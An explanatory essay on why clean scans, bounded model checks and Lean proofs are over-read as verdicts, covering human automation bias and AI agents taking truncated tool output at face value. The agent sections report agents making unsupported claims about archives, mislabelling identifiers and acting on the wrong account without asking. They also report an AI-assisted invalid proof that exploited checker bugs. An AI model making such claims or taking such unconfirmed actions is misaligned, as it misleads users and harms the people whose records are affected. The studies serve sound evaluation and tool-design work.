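The last assumption does not hold for a clean static scan. The web shop's analyzer read 340 files, but these can't be counted as 340 passes because the analyzer would miss many flawed files. Suppose eight of the files are flawed. With a recall of 0.291 and independent misses, the analyzer would miss all eight about 6% of the time, so a clean result is not enough to rule out eight flawed files at the 95% level.

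### Analyses that settle a question

If the recall is 1, the term p(1 − r) is zero, and a clean result brings the chance of a flaw to zero whatever the prior was. Some methods achieve this for a precisely stated property, such as "the program never reads outside an array", as long as certain assumptions hold. The remaining doubt is whether those assumptions hold and whether the property is the one people care about.

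An analysis is sound for a property if it confirms the property only when no run of the program can violate it. The usual technique is over-approximation, in which the analysis covers everything the program can do and some things it can't. For example, it may record only that an array position lies between 0 and 9 when the program uses only 2 and 7. If the array has ten elements, every position in that range is valid, so the access is safe. If it has eight, the analyzer raises a false alarm about positions 8 and 9.

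A sound result covers only the properties that the analyzer checks. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) ran several analyzers on the same code and found that each focused on a different set of weaknesses. IKOS, the most rigorous, missed a memory leak that the simpler Clang-tidy detected.

### What "successful" covers in bounded model checking

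Bounded model checking examines every run of a program up to a chosen length. CBMC, a checker for C programs, replaces each loop with k copies of its body, translates the program into a logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether any input could violate a property. The result covers all inputs, which no test suite could try, but only the runs in which no loop goes beyond k copies. Debian's *goto-analyzer* manual page therefore describes CBMC as under-approximating a program's behaviour, because it leaves out longer runs.

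Diffblue's *CProver manual* gives the example of a loop that takes and releases a lock, which keeps two parts of a program from using the same thing at once. CBMC finds an error with a bound of two but not with a bound of one. The program lowers a counter at the end of each pass, even when it failed to get the lock. After one such pass the counter is no longer zero, so on the next pass the program releases a lock it does not hold.

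CBMC can check whether the bound was high enough. It adds an "unwinding assertion" after the last copy of the loop, which fails if the loop could run again. The manual shows that a bound of six passes this check for a binary search through 16 elements, so the result covers every run of that function. Many loops, such as the main loop of a server, have no upper limit, and Diffblue recommends using CBMC on these only to find bugs.

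CBMC has enabled unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, according to Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc*. A "successful" result from an older version, or from a run with the option switched off, may cover only the first few iterations of a loop. The unwinding limit is also easy to misread. The tutorial *Loop unwinding* explains that a setting of 11 covers ten iterations of its example loop, and raises the possibility of an error on the eleventh.

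### What "checked in Lean" means

Machine-checked proofs can cover loops of any length. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they intended.

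In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena Project, asks four questions about claims that a proof has been checked in Lean. He asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

His example for the first question is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is a bigger problem, because Lean will accept its proof. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released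 with Lean code in October 2026, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

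Compiling can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores.

The third question matters because Lean's editor shows blue check marks next to a theorem even if the proof relies on an earlier result that nobody has finished proving. Programmers mark such gaps with the word "sorry", and a command that lists a proof's axioms exposes them. The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. Comparator checks the proof against a statement the user has written separately.

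The last concern is bugs in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's creator, describes an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for a second checker, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when errors are accidental, but it is weaker when an AI system searches for a proof the checkers will accept. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier, so the updated version of either program would reject the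 proof.

According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 passes all four tests. Its statement uses a one-line definition that was already in Lean's mathematics library, dozens of people compiled the code, comparator confirmed that the code proves that statement, and every kernel accepted the proof. People can therefore be confident in the result without understanding the 17 million lines of code.

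Proofs about software need more assumptions because a program runs on other software and on hardware. A comment on Hacker News (2026) describes a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The error did not affect the kernel, but a proof that a compiled program is correct assumes that the runtime works correctly.

Even the strongest kind of result, a formal proof, can be reported as showing more than it does. In November 2026, Google DeepMind proved that the cryptographic code in an Arm version of libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal, matches its formal specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* says this means "Signal is safe". The proof rules out a mismatch between that code and the specification, if the model of the processor is right. It does not cover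 the app's screens, the phone it runs on, or the user adding a stranger to a group chat by mistake.

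## Why people treat a limited result as a verdict

Many people stop looking for flaws after a clean scan, although applying Bayes' rule to a typical one would lead them to keep looking almost as hard as before. Psychologists have studied this habit mostly in aviation, industrial process control and medicine.

### Automation bias and complacency

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave automation bias its standard definition in the 1990s: the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cue can be an alert, a recommendation or the absence of either.

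The definition covers two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. A commission error is acting on incorrect advice from the aid. In the web shop, a developer who sees "0 findings" and doesn't read the login code makes an omission error if that code has a flaw. She makes a commission error if she rewrites sound code because of a false warning. A clean result mostly leads to omission errors.

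Complacency, a related idea, is the habit of checking a reliable system too rarely. Researchers usually treated it separately from automation bias until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained them through attention. Complacency arises when a person must divide attention between manual tasks and an automated one. Suppose an operator steers by hand while an automated monitor checks the engine. Attention to the steering helps immediately, while a glance at the engine gauges usually confirms what the monitor already showed, so the operator looks at the gauges less often. As long as the monitor works, this does no harm, which encourages the operator to look even less. When the monitor misses a fault, the operator is not looking at the gauges that show it.

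Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals. The example suggests why practice does not remove complacency. Expertise helps a person interpret a gauge, but only after she has looked at it, and when she practices with a monitor that is usually right, skipping the check rarely does harm.

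Failing to check the relevant information is part of the problem, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) also cites experiments in which some people called up all the information they needed to see that an automated aid was wrong and still followed it.

Lyell and colleagues write that most human factors researchers expect automation bias only when people are multitasking, but that it also occurs in some single tasks, perhaps depending on how hard it is to check the automation. A scan warning about line 88 is fairly easy to check because the reader knows where to look, but checking "0 findings" would mean reviewing the whole repository, which is the work the scan was supposed to save.

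### Problems that no alert pointed out

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the system for them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task, because those with it missed events that it failed to announce. Some computer users also followed its recommendations when these contradicted both their training and other indicators that were always right.

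Lyell and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment with 120 medical students in their final two years. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients in a simulated computer system, and each case included one medicine the patient should not receive. In three cases the system raised a correct alert. In three it had no alerts, and the students knew this. In the other three it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check.

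Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced the total number of prescribing errors by 58.8%, and wrong alerts increased it by 86.6%.

| Alerts | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues report that students missed 28.7% more dangerous medicines (omission errors) when the alert failed to appear. The miss rate rose from 49.1% to 77.8%, so 28.7 is the increase in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 58%.

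The students with wrong alerts did worse than the students without alerts. They had a system that seemed to be checking their work, while the students without alerts knew that nothing was. An analyzer that fails to parse 60 files and then prints "0 findings" puts its reader in the same position as the students with wrong alerts, because those files seem to have been checked when they were not.

The experiment differs from a clean scan because each case with a missing alert also had a false one, which may have drawn the students' attention or made them feel they had already found the problem. The size of the effect may also be different among experienced doctors, since the participants were students and their prescriptions had no consequences. Interruptions and longer cases made no measurable difference, which is slight evidence against an explanation based on attention. However, the longer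 cases were hardly more difficult even for students without alerts, and the screen helped interrupted students find their place again.

Experienced readers of medical images make similar errors. Lyell and colleagues cite two studies of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). In the first, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers a set of mammograms with the software's marks and 19 other readers the same set without them. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software handled wrongly. The readers with the software detected fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

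In the second study, Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) grouped 50 readers by skill and analysed their decisions. The software slightly improved detection of the easier cancers by the 44 less skilled readers. For the six most skilled, it reduced detection of the difficult cancers by about 15 percentage points. Six readers is a small group, but the result makes sense because the best readers would have found some of the difficult cancers on their own. They therefore had the most detections to lose when an unmarked image made them search less.

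Missing advice can also be less harmful than wrong advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people got used to a decision aid that worked perfectly in a simulated process control task. When the aid first failed, it gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. The group without advice became slower and somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

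A clean scan that misses a flaw probably works more like wrong advice than like the milder kind of failure, even though it gives no warning. The people in the first group could see that the aid had stopped helping, so they knew they had to diagnose the fault themselves, but a reader of "0 findings" usually sees a finished run with a success status. A scan that stopped with an error message, as CodeQL did when it found no source code, would be closer to the milder case.

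### Acting on a wrong flag

Commission errors can be very frequent. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

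These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did compared with having no suggestions. Right suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair, and some of the drop may come from differences between the cases. Still, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although the task was part of their regular work.

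In a smaller study, false marks from an AI tool had no apparent effect on the most experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the cases with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

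Experience probably helps more against false flags than against missing ones. An expert can examine and reject a false mark on a mammogram or a false warning about a line of code, but a missing flag gives her nothing specific to examine. This fits the results on the skilled mammogram readers, though nobody has compared the two kinds of error in the same group of software experts.

### What programmers believe about their analyzers

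For *False negative* (2023), Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 people who work with software about their use of static analyzers. The interviewees included developers, managers and engineers working on car sensors, financial systems, healthcare and other products.

Most interviewees expected an analyzer to find every flaw of the kinds it claims to detect, though none thought it finds everything. That expectation is much stronger than Li and colleagues' measurements support. When asked whether it rested on belief or evidence, one engineer said belief, and pointed to the tools' good user ratings and the many stars (similar to "likes") on their code repositories.

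Few of the practitioners had looked for better evidence. Six said they had chosen their analyzer only for its popularity, documentation or ease of use. Others followed a manager's decision or a colleague's habit, and some needed a tool to comply with a regulation. Only one had tested several analyzers on his own examples before choosing. Most did not know of any benchmarks, and those who did thought them too simple or suspected vendors of writing them to suit their own products.

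Most of the practitioners said they had experienced missed flaws but had not been harmed by them, because they expected manual review to catch what the analyzer missed. They also said they used analyzers because manual review has blind spots. Ami and colleagues call this a paradox, since the practitioners rely on each check to cover the other's gaps.

An analyzer and human reviewers can catch some of each other's misses, but only if the reviewers search as thoroughly as they would have without the scan. If a clean scan makes them search less, they become more likely to miss the same problems the analyzer missed.

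Experience also could not easily correct the practitioners' beliefs. An analyzer does not report the flaws it misses, so users learn about one only when someone finds it another way. The engineer who relied on ratings said of missed flaws that "no one ever reports about false negatives" and that his team didn't check for them. A false warning, by contrast, takes up someone's afternoon and becomes known immediately. A team that says it has never had a problem may therefore have a good analyzer, reviewers who caught the rest, or flaws that no one has found.

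Nearly all the practitioners said they would accept more false warnings in return for fewer missed flaws. One would accept five false warnings for each missed flaw avoided. The engineer working on car sensors was more emphatic, because one bug had cost his company millions. The company had two analyzers that could have caught the bug, but management had decided not to run them because the change was a minor fix. The loss came from relying too much on a person's judgement that a small change was safe, not from trusting a tool.

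Ami and colleagues recruited half of their 20 interviewees from a survey and half through their own contacts, and they do not claim that the group represents developers in general. Interviews also measure what people say, which may differ from what they do. Slides from the National Academies, the US scientific academies, distinguish trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and report that the two are often only weakly correlated. A developer who tells an interviewer that no tool finds everything may still merge the code as soon as a scan finds nothing.

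### Reviewers who start from an AI's list

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recorded the actions of 29 developers as they reviewed small programs. The developers had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and documentation that did not match the code. They analysed 72 reviews in three groups of 24. In the first group, developers started without a review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which they could edit, delete or extend. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automated.

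The developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept, on average, 7.1 of the 8.8 issues it raised. Their final reviews were longer than those written by hand (about 28 sentences against 16) and reported more issues (11.8 on average against 7.7). Yet both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed 42% of these problems on average, so the developers added little.

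If ChatGPT's misses had been independent of the developers' own, a developer who could find half the problems alone would have ended up with the 42% that ChatGPT found plus half of the 58% it missed, or about 71% in total. The expected total is lower than that, because people and AI tend to find the same easy problems. If ChatGPT had found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, the total would have stayed at 50%. The actual result was at the bottom of this range. The calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but the review seems to have replaced part of the developers' own search.

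The locations of the developers' comments support the same conclusion. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, and different people chose different places. Those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 lines and mostly stayed with the places it had marked. The problems ChatGPT missed included a serious bug in a number-conversion program, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

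The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. In one comment, ChatGPT suggested explaining code that both raters thought was already clear enough. A long list of such comments can make a review look thorough. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found a similar mismatch on real projects when it compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the humans but spotted only 10% of the problems they had raised.

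The third group in Tufano and colleagues' experiment used an essentially perfect list, and its members usually reported every planted problem. They finished no faster than the developers working alone, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They verified what was on the list but neglected the rest of the program, which is how even careful people make omission errors.

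An AI review also did not make the developers more confident in their final reviews. This complicates the common description of automation bias as a false sense of security. People can search less without feeling surer of the result, so asking them how confident they are would not reveal the problem.

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then, so a developer who looks only where Yang and colleagues' best agent points will miss less than the developers in 2024 did. But Yang and colleagues' combined figure of 82.1% for people and that agent assumes that people keep searching as they did before. If people work only from the agent's list, the figure will fall towards the agent's own 71.9%. Nobody has yet repeated Tufano and colleagues' experiment with agents this strong, so it is unclear how far it will fall.

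### When relying on the tool is reasonable

The experiments above mostly examine what happens when the aid is wrong. That is the right way to show that automation can mislead people, but it can make sensible behaviour look like a bias. Nobody can verify everything, and a person who relies on a tool that is right 99% of the time will sometimes be wrong because of it. The definition by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues doesn't specify how much information seeking is enough, and some such standard is needed to separate over-reliance from a reasonable decision to save time.

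By one standard, a further check is worth doing if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the chance that a flaw remains, times the chance that the check finds it, times the cost of leaving it in. Suppose a missed flaw would cost the web shop €50,000, and a manual review costs €2,000 and finds half of all flaws. If the chance of a flaw is 20% before the scan, the review is worth €5,000. A clean result from the illustrative analyzer lowers the chance to 16.5% and the review's worth to €4,125, so the company should still do it. A clean result from the strong analyzer lowers them to 2.7% and €675, so skipping the review is reasonable.

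A developer who reads "0 findings" and moves on may be over-relying on the analyzer or making a sound decision. Judging which it is requires knowing the analyzer's recall, and most of the practitioners in Ami and colleagues' interviews didn't know it.

The prescribing experiment allows a rough estimate of when an aid does more good than harm. Students missed 49.1% of dangerous medicines without alerts, 8.3% when a correct alert appeared and 77.8% when the alert was missing. If an aid flags a share r of the dangerous medicines, and people behave as the students did, they will miss

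8.3r + 77.8(1 − r)

percent of them. This is below 49.1 only if r is greater than about 0.41. An aid that catches fewer than four in ten problems would then leave its users worse off than no aid, even though every correct alert helps. With the illustrative analyzer's recall of 29.1%, users would miss about 58%.

This calculation applies a result about prescriptions to a different kind of work, so the 41% threshold should not be used as a rule for software. The researchers had also told the students that the alerts were highly accurate, and people who knew that an aid was weak might rely on it less. The more robust general point is that an aid with low recall can make things worse when people search less because of it, and the harm depends on how much less they search.

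People check a tool less as it becomes more accurate, so they are worse at catching its remaining errors. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias. In a talk called *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation, which helps when it is right but hurts when it fails, to a tree that falls harder the higher it is. Overall results can still improve, because a more accurate tool leaves fewer errors to catch.

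Large trials of AI in medicine show that people can benefit from its support. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which radiologists read mammograms either with the usual two readers or with AI support. With AI they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would indicate extra missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76). Some readers may well have missed cancers because the AI did not flag them, but if so, its correct flags made up for it. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from relying on AI weaker than the evidence of benefit in such detection tasks, because the studies showing harm were smaller or had weaker designs.

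Automation bias may also be less common in everyday work than in the laboratory. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with a suggested diagnosis. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals. If the doctors had been copying the reports, their notes would probably have differed from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. A classifier could tell the two groups of notes apart hardly better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57, and the researchers found no significant difference in any of five parts of the notes, such as diagnoses and test orders. They call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

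That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason that a report of no findings doesn't prove there are no flaws. The classifier might have missed a difference, particularly if it affected only a few patients. Copying also can't be detected when the doctor would have written the same thing anyway. The chatbot's reports largely agreed with the doctors' notes on the diagnosis in 66.7% of the cases compared, and in most of the others the doctor had left the note blank. Finding omission errors would require checking whether the doctors also missed what the chatbot missed for the same patients.

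The trial counts against the idea that busy doctors adopt whatever a machine suggests. The doctors spent about 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter than without the chatbot. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 listed the diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Yet the researchers detected no change in the doctors' notes.

People can also make the opposite mistake and use a good tool too little. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach call this disuse, in contrast to misuse, which is relying on automation too much. The National Academies slides call one common cause the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a tool or turn it off after enough false alarms. Ami and colleagues describe two practitioners with similar experiences. One had tried several analyzers on a web server and got only false positives, because a web server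 has to handle suspicious-looking requests. The other had told his employer that a tool with 80% false positives was a waste of time.

Disuse can happen even when the tool would clearly help. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it would have scored higher if they had relied on it uncritically. They either didn't ask it the right questions or didn't accept its answers.

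A programmer who has seen hundreds of useless warnings may start to close new ones without reading them. One of the practitioners, who works on systems for law enforcement, described how a real issue can look familiar enough that someone marks it as a false positive. The same programmer can still take an empty report as good news, because she has learned from false alarms that the analyzer's warnings are unreliable, but very little about how often it misses flaws.

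People do adjust when a tool's errors are visible. In an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 260 people chose job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores, and some of them received scores that were biased against certain applicants. About 60% of this group did not report noticing the bias when asked, but the group as a whole changed more scores than the people with the unbiased algorithm did. They could compare each score with the applicant's qualifications, so scores could look wrong even to people who could not say why. Someone reading an empty list of findings has no such comparison to make.

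## How AI agents take tool output at face value

An AI agent that runs a scan learns the result only through text. The model writes a tool call, and the software around the model, known as the harness, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that even a tool's failure reaches the model only as more text in that conversation.

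The text comes from a formatter, a piece of code that turns a tool's internal result into words or fields for the model to read. In the web shop case, the analyzer's result includes the 60 files that failed to parse, but its formatter prints "0 findings". An agent might be able to open the log, but "0 findings" gives it no reason to.

Two different errors can follow. An agent can accept a false output, such as a search result that names the wrong head of government. It can also over-read an output that is correct but incomplete, for example by reporting "0 findings" as a result about all 400 files. Catching a false output takes another source of information. An incomplete output is easier to repair, because the tool's code usually holds the missing fact and could print it. (Both errors differ from an agent misreporting its own work, such as claiming to have run a test that it never ran.)

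### Twenty documents out of 4,772

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a digitized archive of 17,807 historical documents. Its date search tool fetches at most 20 documents. The archive holds 4,772 documents for 1920, but the tool's output for that year began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent could not see the database or the code, so it went through the 20 documents and moved on. The same could happen for 90 different years. The keyword search had a similar defect with a limit of 10, and its formatter could not print the total because it never received it.

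Another tool searched for a word within one document but read only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field, such as the transcript or the translation. It mentioned this limit when it found the word, but when it found nothing, it printed "Searched the FULL text" and left the limit out, although that is when the limit matters. Fourteen documents had transcripts longer than the limit, and in seven of them at least one word first appeared beyond it. In one case, the tool read 97% of a 1,031,201-character transcript and stopped 72 characters before the word.

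Two more defects involved numbers that could be misread. The in-document search estimated a word's page from its position in the text, and an early draft of the formatter printed the estimate as a known page number. A code review caught this before release. The system also numbered documents and page scans separately, using plain integers for both, and all but two document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent once cited a document number as a scan number, so the reference looked valid but pointed to the wrong item.

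The search itself worked in each case. The message "Found 20 document(s)" is true if "found" means "fetched". "Searched the FULL text" is false, but the tool correctly reported no match in the characters it had read.

### The same results in a different wording

Jeffries tested how much the wording mattered with 40 real tool results, ten for each type of defect. Jeffries wrote each result in two versions, one with the defect and one repaired. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same question five times from each version, for a total of 1,200 runs. For each case, Jeffries had listed in advance the claims that the database contradicted or the evidence could not support. Two models checked each answer for these claims, and a human settled their disagreements. The main results come from 32 cases because the other eight were used to adjust the grading instructions.

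| Defect | Old wording (example) | Repaired wording (example) | Unsupported claims, old | Unsupported claims, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Searched the FULL text" | Only the first 1,000,000 characters searched | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | "Found 20 document(s)" | "Showing the first 20 of 4772" | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | "page 8 of 14" | "ESTIMATED page 8 of 14" | 100% | 20% |
| Identifier source | Document 1064 | doc:1064 | 100% | 94% |

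The completeness figure starts lower because the grading allowed true answers such as "the search returned 20" and counted only claims about the whole archive as errors. Most of the agents were not careful enough to limit their answers to what the search returned. Some of the remaining errors about uncertainty came from a second page number on the same line, which the tool had calculated from the same estimate but the label did not clearly cover.

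Labels hardly helped with identifiers. The user wanted a scan number that the output did not contain, and only 7 of 120 answers with the repaired wording correctly said so. Most of the others presented the document number as a scan number, although it was labeled "doc". Jeffries concluded that the code has to enforce this distinction, for instance by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs.

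The experiment does not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the repaired wording mixed facts with instructions. The repaired scope text gave the limit and included an instruction not to tell the user that the word was absent. The old scope text instead included permission, stating that the agent "may tell the user the term does not appear" in the transcript, so part of the 100% measures agents doing what the tool permitted. In the identifier example that Jeffries prints, the repair is only the label. Identifiers may be a harder problem, or they may just have received the weakest repair.

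Jeffries chose the cases from known failures, and each agent had to answer from one output without calling any other tool. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such errors happen in ordinary use, where an agent can investigate further.

### Verifiers that read the same text

Some systems add a second model, called a verifier, to check the agent's answer against the tool output. To test verifiers, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case, such as a claim that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three models judged each answer twice, once with the old tool output and once with the repaired output.

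The verifiers gave 90 verdicts under each wording on 30 false answers about scope, completeness and uncertainty. They accepted the false answer every time with the old wording and rejected it every time with the repaired wording. On identifiers, acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

The verifiers were asked whether the tool output supported every claim in the answer. Accepting the answer was at least defensible on that question, because the output reported 20 documents and listed them. Jeffries therefore ran a control with 46 false answers that agents had actually written, each judged by two verifiers. When asked whether the answer was supported, the verifiers accepted it 96% of the time when they saw only the tool output, and 61% of the time after Jeffries added the missing facts. When asked whether the answer was correct, they accepted it 98% of the time with only the tool output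 and never with the added facts.

So neither the better question nor the facts were enough alone. But the control contained only false answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

A verifier that reads only what the agent read adds almost no independent evidence, much like a second run of the same analyzer. It needs access to something the agent lacked, such as the database, the code or a log of what the tool skipped.

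The missing facts were usually in the code, so Jeffries also wrote a prompt that has a coding agent compare each formatter's text with what the tool does. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each rediscovered the two defects still in the archive system, and together they reported twelve more. One was a search that retrieved five results and silently returned three. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, the prompt revealed a tool that reported messages outside its recent-history window as "not found", and the maintainers merged a fix. In Hermes, another open-source agent system, it revealed a file search that cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. Jeffries wrote the prompt after learning of the archive system's defects, so its success there is weaker evidence that it works than its success on the two outside projects.

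### A note, a count or a full list

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, come closer to separating disclosure from instruction. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match that name. The researchers varied only what the search printed and measured how often the agent cancelled a reservation without asking which one the user meant. They ran 16 such tasks on 36 earlier models and on three of the newest in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

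| What the search printed | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Earlier models ignored the purely factual note, while the newest ones nearly always stopped. When the limit appeared only in the tool's general description and not beside the result, however, the newest models still acted in 38–81% of runs. Plain disclosure beside the result can therefore be enough for current models, at least when the next step is irreversible. Agents may be less cautious when making claims in answers, which is what Jeffries measured.

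A vague note also makes agents stop when they don't need to. The newest models stopped just as often when the reservation shown with the note was the only one, because they couldn't tell this from a case where there were others. An exact count avoids the problem, since an agent that sees a count of one can go ahead.

When nothing indicated that a second reservation existed, the newest models acted about as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that this has to happen. If everything an agent is allowed to read is the same whether there is one match or two, then no agent, however capable, can act less often in the two-match case before it asks the user something. Better models will learn to follow up on hints, but they can't follow up on 60 unparsed files if no output they can reach mentions them.

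A user's wording can also make an agent pay attention to a number. In another set of tasks, the record showed that a folder contained one item. When the user just asked the agent to delete the folder, reliable earlier models went ahead in 67% of runs. When the user added that the folder was empty, they went ahead in 28%, because the claim gave them something to check the number against. For the same reason, asking an agent to confirm that the analyzer parsed every file might work better than asking it to run a scan, though Zhao and colleagues did not test scanners.

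Lookup tools often cap their results without indicating that more records exist. Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools, some from agent benchmarks and the rest from agent toolkits and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Of the toolkit and MCP tools that cap their results, about two in five give no such indication. Sometimes the underlying service provides one and the tool drops it. For example, the payment company Stripe flags incomplete lists, but an agent tool built on its service omits the flag.

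To see the effects of this, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop whose lookup tool returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong person, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account or used its payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Returning every match reduced the damage, but the agents then often revealed one customer's data to the other. The best version of the tool returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. It removed both problems by design and let the agents complete as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and zip code, provided the user knew the address and told the truth.

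### Output that never reaches the model

An agent can miss part of a tool's output even when the formatter prints all of it, because harnesses shorten long outputs. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in an agent that searches operating system traces for the causes of faults. In 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, at a fixed length, even though the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window.

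Cutting tool output at a fixed length removes whatever comes last. One list of running containers (isolated units in which programs run) reached the model in 4.7% of the calls the researchers examined, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. In a recording from a real deployment, the cut deleted all 128 records that could have pointed to the faulty container. If an analyzer listed its skipped files after its findings, a cut like this would remove that list first.

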